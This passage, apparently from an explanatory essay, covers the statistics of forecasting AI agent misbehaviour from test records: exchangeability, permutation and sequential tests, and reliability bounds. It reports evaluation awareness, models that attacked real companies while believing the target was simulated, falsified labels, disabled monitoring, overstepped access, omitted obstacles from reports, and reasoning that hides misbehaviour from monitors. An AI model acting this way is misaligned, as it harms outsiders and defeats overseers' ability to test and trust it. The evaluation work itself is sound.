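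For 1,000 clean tests this is about 2.6%. For 100,000 it is still 2.5%.

More testing shrinks only the first term. The rate in tests has the same uniform prior under both hypotheses, so the probability of $n$ clean tests is $1/(n+1)$ under each. Clean tests therefore don't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, and the 5% stays at 5% however many tests the agent passes.

If $w$ is the weight on unrelated rates and $m$ is the expected rate in real use under that hypothesis, the forecast can't fall below $wm$. A uniform prior makes $m$ one half, which is pessimistic for most coding agents. A Beta prior with $a=1$ and $b=9$ has a mean of 10%, which reduces the lower bound to 0.5% when $w$ is 5%. To get the bound below 1 in 10,000 with the same mean, the tester would have to put less than 0.1% on unrelated rates.

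Real runs can shift the weight, and a few of them go a long way:

| Results so far | Next real run, if the unrelated rate has a uniform prior | Next real run, if its prior mean is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean tests | 2.6% | 0.59% |
| 100,000 clean tests | 2.5% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 clean tests and 10 clean real runs | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 clean tests and one real run, with an edit | 64% | 15% |

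After so many clean tests, ten clean real runs had a probability of about 99% if tests and real use share a single rate, but only 1/11 if the rates are unrelated and have uniform priors. Observing ten clean real runs therefore lowers the weight on unrelated rates from 5% to about 0.5%. If the first real run had instead contained an edit, that weight would have risen from 5% to 96%.

A developer usually wants to forecast an agent's behaviour before anyone uses it, and so has to rely on indirect evidence. Earlier models may have records from both testing and use, which indicate how often behaviour in the two agreed. The tester can also make a test more realistic in steps and check whether the behaviour changes.

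The forecast is worse if the tester suspects that the agent recognises tests than if the tester suspects unrelated rates. Suppose the 5% goes to the hypothesis that the agent recognises every test and never cheats in one, while its rate in real use has a uniform prior. Under that hypothesis, a clean record is certain, so 1,000 clean tests raise its probability from 5% to 98%, and the forecast for the first real run rises to 49%. The increase is large because 1,000 clean runs are very improbable under a uniform prior on the shared rate. If the tester had put half of that prior on $\theta = 0$, as Haldane proposed, the hypothesis's probability would rise only to about 9.5%, and the forecast would be 4.8%.

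### Can models tell a test from real use?

Newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of regression, because he expects such scores to become more misleading as models become more aware of being tested.

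OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Across six scenarios, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. In one scenario, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With that many runs, the rate in that scenario is known to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the rate in other settings remains uncertain. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

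A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and real use when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models studied, the best probe had a more than 70% chance of rating a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real-use prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The information is therefore present in the models, but this result doesn't show that it affects their behaviour.

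Some clues that a model is being tested may be impossible to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. The researchers summarised tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them in the same testing software as invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research. If a model suspects the invented scenarios more often than the tasks from real use, the task itself must be part of the reason. Many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test as soon as it reads such a task, however convincing the files are.

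OpenAI points out that awareness of being tested can make a model behave worse as well as better, since a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless. Raising every measured rate of bad behaviour to correct for awareness could therefore make some forecasts worse.

### Tests that turned out to be real

Carelessness of this kind has already harmed outsiders. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In each incident, the task was to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

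Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment of the incidents found that the models handled the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated while it published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

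Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed each piece of computer output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of them that way.

Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript and varied how real the surroundings looked. At the later point, the model was about to commit to uploading the package. Hints that the surroundings were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the permitted environment stayed near 45%. At the earlier point, the share in which it acted outside that environment stayed between about 74% and 89%, whatever the hints. Only an explicit statement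 that the machine was live on the public internet made a large difference to the model's behaviour. With that statement, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

When the hints were ambiguous, a test and a real system were close to being the same kind of trial for this model, even though its stated beliefs changed a great deal. They became different kinds of trial once the evidence was unambiguous. Dividing runs by what the model said about its surroundings would therefore have grouped them wrongly. As Anthropic acknowledges, the experiment is limited because each restarted run inherited a transcript already full of the model's earlier actions, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had begun.

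Direct evidence of such momentum came from a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A short test that puts the rule just before the chance to break it is therefore a different kind of trial from a ten-hour job with the rule at the start.

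The incidents also show that a low pooled rate can hide a high rate in a particular situation. The first three incidents comprised six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. But when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Almost none of the other runs had put a model in that situation. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

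### Bringing the two kinds together

Developers can also take their tests from real use. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. For each task, the testers kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had the new model produce the next turn. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then graded each turn for misbehaviour.

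GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as switching off monitoring or deleting stored data without approval. Its rate was 0.063%, compared with 0.135% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. To check how realistic the simulated runs were, OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time; it would have done so 50% of the time if it could not tell them apart.

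The simulated runs are much better evidence about Codex at OpenAI than invented dilemmas would be. Their tasks are a sample of the actual work, so the tester doesn't have to guess which prompts occur, and few of the runs look staged. Still, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

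OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that outside customers use the agent differently from its staff. Because the measured rate is so low, even a small doubt about whether it applies to customers can change the forecast a lot. If a tester sees a 1% chance that the rate among customers is unrelated to the measured rate, and would expect a rate of 10% in that case, that possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the forecast, which is more than the whole measured rate.

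Realistic tests can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden copy of the answer in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden copy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI also used difficult hacking tasks, but in its simulations internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in these simulations.

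In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation, so AISI can't yet tell whether it would misbehave in the same way towards a real target. A tester who had seen only the planted-answer test might have judged the model safe to leave unsupervised on a hard problem. The two tests are different kinds of trial, and real use may resemble one of them or neither.

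### New versions and patches

A new version of a model starts a new kind of trial, even when its name and users stay the same. In the rebuilt Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from 80%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the lower rate may not predict behaviour in real use either.

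New versions of a model rarely improve evenly across behaviours. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out obstacles when reporting its work. So the old version's record is a better guide to some of the new version's behaviours than to others.

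A longer record of one version also does little to help predict the next version's behaviour. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, observes that the long-run frequency of a single exchangeable series is only one observation from the distribution of such frequencies. A developer with five versions therefore has only five observations of how $\theta$ varies between versions, however long each version's record is.

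Patches need more care than ordinary updates because they are made in response to test results. Suppose the coding agent edited the tests in 20 of 100 runs, the developer retrained it to stop, and the next 100 runs were clean. Pooling all 200 runs gives a forecast of 21/202, or about 10%, which fits neither version. Using only the new runs gives 1/102, or about 1%. The date of this change is known, unlike that of a permanent switch within a series, so the tester can at least group the runs by version.

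The 1% is a fair forecast for more runs of the same test. But the retraining may have taught the agent to leave the tests alone only in tasks like those the developer used. Let the tester give that a probability of 30%, and suppose that the old rate of about 21% would then persist in real use. The forecast for a real run is

$$0.3\cdot\tfrac{21}{102} + 0.7\cdot\tfrac{1}{102} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7%. Further clean runs of the old test can't bring it below about 6%, because a narrow repair and a general one predict them equally well. A fresh test that played no part in the repair can separate the two, if it differs from the old one in the ways that real use does.

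OpenAI now reports which of its tests it built after training had finished. One of these measured whether models work around restrictions such as denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Since the test didn't exist during training, the improvement can't come from training on it. Anthropic likewise used a separate test and found that additional alignment training had reduced the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. Both companies have also added tests modelled on past incidents. These tests are good for catching the same failures again, but they become weaker evidence about other failures once developers train against them.

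### When the process responds to forecasts

Testing, patching and retesting form a loop in which each forecast may change what the agent does next. Lu's paper concerns such systems and distinguishes probability's role in keeping a forecaster's beliefs consistent as results arrive from its role in describing how often something happens over repeated trials. Correct forecasts and the observed frequency converge to the same $\theta$ in an exchangeable series, but they may not in a loop.

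A forecast may lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a tester announces a 30% chance that an agent will edit the test files, and the developer responds by making those files read-only, there will be no edit. That result neither supports nor refutes the forecast, because the forecast was about an agent that could write to the files, and nobody ran that agent.

The long-run frequency may not exist even if every forecast is correct. Suppose the agent edits tests in 10% of runs under loose instructions and 2% under strict ones, and everyone knows both rates. The developer tightens the instructions after a spell of high forecasts and loosens them after a spell of low ones. Each spell lasts until the total number of runs has grown tenfold. The overall share of runs with an edit then keeps moving between about 2.7% and 9.3%, so there is no single long-run frequency that $\theta$ could represent.

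Lu notes that even without exchangeability, the average gap between forecasts and results shrinks to zero if each forecast is correct given what has happened so far. In the example, edits appear in 2% of the runs forecast at 2% and in 10% of those forecast at 10%. But consistency alone doesn't make forecasts correct. If a tester assumed exchangeability and forecast from the overall share of runs with edits, the forecasts would be perfectly consistent, but too high for most of each strict spell and too low for most of each loose one.

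Lu recommends that anyone claiming a frequency state what stays fixed. For the coding agent, the tester could forecast further runs on the condition that nobody changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Or one trial could be the entire procedure, from the first test through every patch to release. The frequency is then the share of released agents that edit tests once in use, and each release gives the developer one observation.

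## How can exchangeability be checked, and what if doubt remains?

A tester whose forecast is conditional on nothing relevant changing can check the record for signs that something did. If the trials were exchangeable, every ordering of the same results was equally likely, so a very unusual ordering is evidence against exchangeability. If the record leaves doubt, the tester can quantify it and calculate its effect on the conclusion.

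### Shuffling the record

A permutation test uses a statistic, a number calculated from the record that would be unusually large or small if the order mattered in the way the tester suspects. The tester calculates it for the real record and for every reordering of it. The p-value is the share of these orderings whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real record's. If the trials are exchangeable, the chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the rate of edits.

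Suppose ten runs of the coding agent give the record 0000011111. An agent that keeps notes may tend to repeat what it did last time, so a natural statistic is the number of streaks, meaning unbroken stretches of equal results. This record has two. If the runs are exchangeable, all 252 orders of five 0s and five 1s are equally likely. Only 0000011111 and 1111100000 have as few as two streaks, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

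The same test does not detect a problem with 0101010101, which has ten streaks, the most possible. A tester who suspected alternation would instead count the orderings with at least as many streaks as the observed record, which gives a p-value of 0.008 for 0101010101 and 1 for 0000011111. The tester has to choose the statistic before seeing the results, because someone who tries twenty statistics on exchangeable data can expect about one p-value below 0.05. Longer records have too many orderings to list (about $10^{29}$ for 50 edits in 100 runs), so a computer draws a few thousand at random.

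Whole transcripts must be scored before they can be tested for exchangeability. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, scores each observation by how strange it looks among the others, using a rule that ignores their order, and then tests the scores. He applied this method to a well-known collection of handwritten digits, counting a digit as strange if it lay closer to digits with a different label than to those with its own. The test gave a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion, which is strong evidence that the digits were not in random order. Shuffling them first would have made them exchangeable and hidden the problem, so a tester should keep an AI system's runs in their original order.

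### Testing while the trials run

A tester who repeats a permutation test after every trial and stops at the first low p-value will get far too many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this by measuring evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against exchangeability. The bets are fair if the trials are exchangeable, and in that case the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20, however many trials are run.

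The difficulty is to find such bets. Suppose the gambler gains $a$ if the next run contains an edit and $b$ if it doesn't. The bet has to be fair for every exchangeable series, including i.i.d. series with any rate $\theta$, so

$$\theta a + (1-\theta)b = 0$$

must hold for all $\theta$ at once. That forces $a$ and $b$ to be zero. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove that bets which lose money on average don't help either, because the gambler's capital could then never rise.

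Vovk's solution is to let the gambler see only part of the record. After each trial, a program compares the latest score with all those so far and computes

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

where $s_i$ is the strangeness score of trial $i$ and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the trials are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that they are not. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, the p-values contain less information than the full data, and this loss makes useful bets possible. Vovk calls the gambler's capital a conformal martingale.

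For the coding agent, let an edit have score 1 and a clean run score 0. In 0000011111, the first five p-values are purely random. The edit on run 6 has a p-value of at most 1/6, the next at most 2/7, and the last at most 1/2. A gambler who expects small p-values could multiply the capital by $2(1-p_n)$ after each run. This bet is fair because the multiplier averages 1 when $p_n$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On this record, \$1 becomes about \$12 on average, which is some evidence against exchangeability but falls short of \$20.

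Over a long clean stretch, this strategy typically loses about a quarter of its capital on every run, so almost nothing would be left by run 500. Vovk therefore adapts CUSUM, a procedure from industrial quality control, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by some factor since any earlier moment. With a factor of 10,000, it raises a false alarm on average at most once in 10,000 exchangeable trials. If the agent starts editing the tests at run 500 and never stops, the alarm comes after about 14 edits, when the rule of succession would still put the chance of another edit at only 3%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends tests of this kind for monitoring deployed learning systems, where the data may change suddenly.

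Ramdas and colleagues let the gambler see everything but compare the winnings with a harder standard. Their e-process is the probability of the record under a Markov chain, averaged over Beta priors with $a=b=1/2$ for its two rates, divided by the record's highest probability under any fixed rate. If the trials are exchangeable, the expected value of this ratio is at most 1 whenever the tester chooses to stop, so a ratio of 20 is again enough to reject exchangeability at the 5% level. The ratio is 34 for 0101010101 but only 3.8 for 0000011111, because the single change from clean runs to edits lowers the record's probability under the chain.

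This test checks only whether one trial influences the next. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a series that repeats 0011 forever. It is completely predictable, but all four transitions are equally common, so the evidence against exchangeability shrinks towards zero. A version that treats the last two results as one state would detect the pattern. But no test can detect every departure from exchangeability. For example, if only the first trial had a different rate, later trials could not reveal it.

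### A clean record passes every test

A thousand runs without an edit have only one ordering, so every shuffle gives the same statistic and the p-value is always 1. In Vovk's test all the scores are tied, so the gambler bets on random numbers. The e-process falls to about 0.009.

A better test of the scores wouldn't help. A series that is certain never to contain an edit is exchangeable and always produces a clean record, so a test that rejected exchangeability after a clean record would always raise a false alarm on that series. Ramdas and colleagues make the same point about a process that is stuck in one state from the start, which nobody can distinguish from i.i.d. trials with a rate of 0 or 1.

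Testers most want to rely on clean records, but the agent that is certain to switch at run 500 looks perfectly exchangeable through run 499. A tester can also record something that varies even when the agent behaves well, such as the number of failed repairs before it finishes. If that number rises steadily over 499 clean runs, a permutation test will detect the trend, and a tester who thinks repeated failure leads to cheating has a reason to worry before the first edit.

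### Has the model behind the interface changed?

A provider may also replace or modify its model partway through a series of tests. Testers can look for this by comparing early and late samples of ordinary output, without waiting for misbehaviour.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use a permutation test to compare early and late samples from a model. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so checking whether they are equal would fail. Instead, they average each token's log probability over the early samples and over the late ones, and use the mean difference between the two averages as the test statistic. They then pool the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split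 gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. In experiments with modified models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

They queried 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models, for more than four months. They compared each day's samples with the next day's and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two didn't answer, so all 37 remain unconfirmed. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and at that rate a three-month test series would have about a 19% chance of including a change. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at one provider to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

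Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach return these probabilities, so they developed a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature 0 the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The method collects 50 reference samples for each of five prompts and later takes three new samples of each. If the tie still holds, the three new samples for a single prompt will all agree a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 times.

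They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that on January 29 it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model under the old name. A tester who had pooled runs from before and after that date would have combined two models without knowing it.

Neither method shows what changed. New hardware can shift the output just as new weights can, and the rate of test editing may stay the same despite the shift. An alarm is a reason to treat the earlier and later runs as different kinds of trial until fresh runs show that their rates agree. Without an alarm, the runs may still not be exchangeable, because an unchanged model may carry something over from one run to the next.

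### When failures come in clusters

A simple model of such carry-over, published by Jerome Klotz in 1973, has two parameters. The failure rate $x$ is the probability that any given trial fails, and $\lambda$ is the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. For $x$ to stay the same from trial to trial, the probability of a failure after a success must be $(1-\lambda)x/(1-x)$. The trials are independent if $\lambda = x$, while failures cluster if $\lambda > x$ and spread out if $\lambda < x$. For known $x$ and $\lambda$, this is a two-state Markov chain, so the series is Markov exchangeable.

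The probability of $n$ clean trials is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

The next table applies this to a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, so $x = 0.001$.

| $\lambda$ | Average length of a cluster of failures | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.7% |
| 0.001 (independent) | about 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98.9% |
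| 1 | endless | 99.9% |

At $\lambda = 0.9$ the system fails just as often overall, but its failures come in clusters of ten, which begin only about once in 10,000 trials. A thousand consecutive tests will probably include no failures.

Spreading failures out barely changes the chance of a clean record. When failures are rare, independent trials seldom produce two in a row, so ruling out consecutive failures changes that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Therefore, only positive dependence matters for a tester with a clean record.

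### Five per cent of doubt

Long before anyone tested language models, engineers had reasons to suspect that software failures cluster. Similar inputs in a row may trigger the same fault, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how much a slight suspicion of clustering should weaken confidence in software that has shown no failures in testing and acts only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. They used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako later applied with Muhammad, to find the lowest confidence that the software meets a target failure rate, consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

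In their main example, the software must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the target for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the United Kingdom. They tried three Beta priors for the failure rate, all with a mean of 1 in 10,000:

| $a$ | $b$ | Confidence before testing that the rate meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 83% |

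The assessor is 90% sure that the trials are independent and assigns 5% probability each to positive and negative dependence. These doubts can apply to any failure rate and strength of dependence, so the method uses the most damaging combination.

With all three priors, the worst-case confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. If the assessor had assumed independence, confidence would have kept rising towards certainty. For the prior with $a = 1$, Salako and Zhao's formula gives roughly the following.

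| Clean tests | Confidence, assuming independence | Worst-case confidence, with 5% doubt each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 2% |

The fall occurs because the worst-case prior puts the 5% probability of positive dependence on systems that miss the target and have $\lambda = 1$. Such a system repeats its first result in every later test. The first test is almost certain to be clean, so a clean record of any length has a probability of nearly 1.

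A good system with independent trials can't match that. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, a million clean tests have a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. The prior gives little weight to much lower rates. Each additional clean test therefore favours the systems with $\lambda = 1$ a little more. This effect is small at first, when the tests mostly rule out bad systems with independent trials. Once those have been ruled out, the 5% with $\lambda = 1$ gains on the good systems, and the two are level after about 190,000 tests.

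Salako and Zhao prove that the fall to zero happens for any nonzero doubt about positive dependence. The 5% for negative dependence does not visibly affect the result.

### Is the worst case too harsh?

A million clean tests can leave an assessor 83% sure that the software has missed its target. This is less absurd than it may seem, because the miss would be slight. Under the worst-case prior, the failure rates that would miss the target after that many tests lie between 1 and about 1.15 in 10,000. Loosening the target wouldn't restore confidence, because the worst-case prior would then shift to rates just above the new target.

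A more serious objection is that when $\lambda = 1$, the failure rate is only the chance that the first trial fails. Once that trial has succeeded, the hypothesis implies that no later trial in the series will fail. The evidence that destroys confidence in the target therefore also supports a forecast of no further failures in the series. Someone who wants to forecast the next run rather than certify a rate has no reason to worry about this hypothesis.

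Salako and Zhao defend taking perfect dependence seriously because clean results may only mean that all the tests were easy or that the judge is failing to report failures. For the coding agent, a judge that never notices edited tests would produce an endless clean record, and so would an agent that can always tell when it is being tested. Either way, the record would be worthless as evidence about real use, where the next run doesn't belong to the same series. Perfect dependence is a crude way to represent these possibilities, but it correctly implies that more tests of the same kind can't rule them out.

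The worst case is much too severe if clustering is the only worry. Suppose the assessor can rule out perfect dependence and instead puts the 5% on $\lambda = 0.9$, where failures come in clusters of ten, with rates just above the target. Confidence is then about 84% after 100,000 clean tests and over 99.9% after a million, because even clustered failures would have appeared by then. Clustering of this kind means more tests are needed, but confidence collapses only if the assessor allows for a possibility that testing can never expose.

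A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), relaxed the requirement for a full prior. In its first example, the assessor is 75% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the target is still 1 in 10,000. Confidence again rises and then falls. If the assessor gives positive dependence a 5% probability, confidence peaks at about 90% after some 35,000 clean tests and is below one half by 300,000.

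Their second example is a reactor protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The assessor gives this a probability of 70%. A faultless system also passes every test with certainty, so perfect dependence no longer gains on it. With 5% on positive dependence, confidence approaches

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.05} \approx 93\%$$

and stays there. As with Haldane's prior, weight on a rate of exactly zero changes the conclusion from a long clean record. It is easier to justify for a simple protection system than for a language model that can write to its test files.

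The third example concerns self-driving cars, where the target is one fatal event in 100 million miles. Confidence eventually falls if there are no failures, as before, but can approach certainty if there are a few. A record with both a failure and a success rules out perfect dependence ($\lambda = 1$), under which every result is the same. Salako and Zhao conclude that a system with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than one with none. However, each failure greatly increases the distance the cars must drive, and if the assessor initially suspected dependence strongly enough, no amount of further driving will help.

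The companion paper also finds that whether assuming independence is too optimistic depends on what else the assessor knows. If the software may be faultless, 100,000 failure-free tests give 99% confidence under independence that the failure rate is below 3.7 in 100,000, and a slight doubt about independence raises this bound only a little. If the software can't be faultless, the bound under independence is 4.7 in 100,000, but a 0.35% doubt about independence raises it to 1 in 10. At that level of doubt, the failure-free tests make perfect dependence about 1% probable, so 99% confidence is barely attainable for any useful bound.

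In the Klotz model, each trial's outcome depends directly only on the previous one, and this dependence stays the same throughout, so the model can't represent a software update, a risk that grows as an agent's notes fill up, or faults that return at certain times of day. Salako and Zhao suggest repeating the analysis with a more general model if the assessor is worried about any of these.

They also advise assessors to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations before running more tests. A tester of the coding agent could give the judge transcripts with deliberately edited tests and check that it reports them. Suppose half of the 5% doubt was assigned to the possibility that the judge misses every edit. If the judge catches the planted edits, the doubt falls to about 2.5%, and the peak of the worst-case confidence in the Sizewell example rises from 83% to 89%, an increase that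 no number of additional clean runs could have achieved.

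## Is exchangeability a fact about the system or a judgement about it?

When the judge catches the planted edits, the tester becomes more confident in a clean record, even though the agent hasn't run again and only the tester's information has changed. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) similarly treated exchangeability as a description of what somebody believes about a series. Fortini and Petrone stress that in his work exchangeability expresses a person's information and is not a physical property of the sequence. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same runs are exchangeable without either misreading the results.

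### Two assessors and one record

Suppose the coding agent has a file of old notes that it can read but not change. Before each run, a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether the agent gets the file. The agent edits the tests in 45% of runs with the file and in 5% of runs without it. Two assessors, Ana and Ben, know both rates and see every score, but only Ana has the log of which runs had the file.

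In the first four runs memory was off, off, on and on, and the scores were 0011. Before seeing the scores, Ana would have compared that record with its reverse as follows:

$$P(0011) = 0.95^2 \times 0.45^2 \approx 0.183 \qquad P(1100) = 0.05^2 \times 0.55^2 \approx 0.00076$$

Ana considers 0011 about 240 times as probable as 1100, so the runs aren't exchangeable for her. Ben is like the tester who saw only the scores while a hidden coin chose the task. For him, every run has a 25% chance of an edit, and both records have probability 0.035. The runs are exchangeable for him, and neither he nor Ana has made a mistake.

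Ana still has the better forecasts, with an average squared error of 0.1475 compared with Ben's 0.1875. But Ben's 25% is accurate as an overall rate, since about a quarter of the runs will contain an edit. If Ana shows him the log, he will stop regarding the runs as exchangeable, even though the agent has not changed.

Although exchangeability is subjective, evidence can bring people to agree about a rate if they already agree about which runs are alike. Two people who both judge a series exchangeable will make nearly the same forecast after enough runs, even if they began with different Beta priors. More scores would not reconcile Ana and Ben. Even after a million runs, Ben, without the log, would still forecast 25% for every run, while Ana's forecast would keep moving between 5% and 45%.

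### The objectivist reply

An engineer might object that this makes a mystery out of a computer program. Let $w$ be the model's weights, $x$ the prompt and $U_i$ the random numbers that the sampler draws in run $i$. If the tester wipes the memory and restores the files before each run, the score is

$$X_i = h(w, x, U_i)$$

where $h$ stands for running the agent and judging the result. Everything except $U_i$ stays the same, and the sampler draws each $U_i$ independently from the same distribution. The scores are therefore i.i.d. by construction, whatever anybody believes about them. A tester who thought the agent was "due" an edit after a long clean stretch would simply be wrong about how the program works.

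The objectivist can also explain Ana and Ben's apparent disagreement. The coin, the notes and the agent together form a process with a 25% rate on every run. Given the log, the rate is 5% on some runs and 45% on others. Both statements are true, but they describe different probability distributions, so Ana and Ben don't really disagree.

Mathematicians can treat exchangeability as a property of a probability distribution, as Shalizi, who isn't a Bayesian, does in *Exchangeable Random Sequences*. He regards de Finetti's theorem as a special case of a broader result that, without reference to anyone's beliefs, splits any stationary process into ergodic ones, whose long-run frequencies settle at fixed values.

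For repeated runs of one prompt, the engineer's argument largely succeeds. Anyone who accepts it must regard the runs as exchangeable, though people may still disagree about the prior $F$ over the rate. A follower of de Finetti can agree and add that the engineer has given everyone an excellent reason to hold the same belief. That reason depends on claims about the set-up that a tester can get wrong, such as that the reset worked and that the provider didn't replace the model.

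The argument applies only to that one prompt. A second prompt $x'$ has its own rate, and so does the first prompt at another temperature or with a new version of the weights. A tester who can't calculate these rates from the weights has to decide how much to infer about $x'$ from the runs of $x$, and nothing in the code specifies this.

Drawing prompts at random from a list extends the engineer's argument a little, but someone still had to choose the prompts on the list.

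### Misbehaviour under two descriptions

Some people hope that exchangeability can justify induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. After 999 runs without misbehaviour, a tester with exchangeable beliefs and a uniform prior must put the chance of misbehaviour on run 1,000 at 1/1,001. This seems to prove that past good behaviour is a reason to expect more of it.

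In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for any such proof. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If these emeralds are evidence that the first one examined after that date will be green, why aren't they equally good evidence that it will be grue, and therefore blue?

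The coding agent has a counterpart. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the agent misbehaves on run $i$, and define a switched score by

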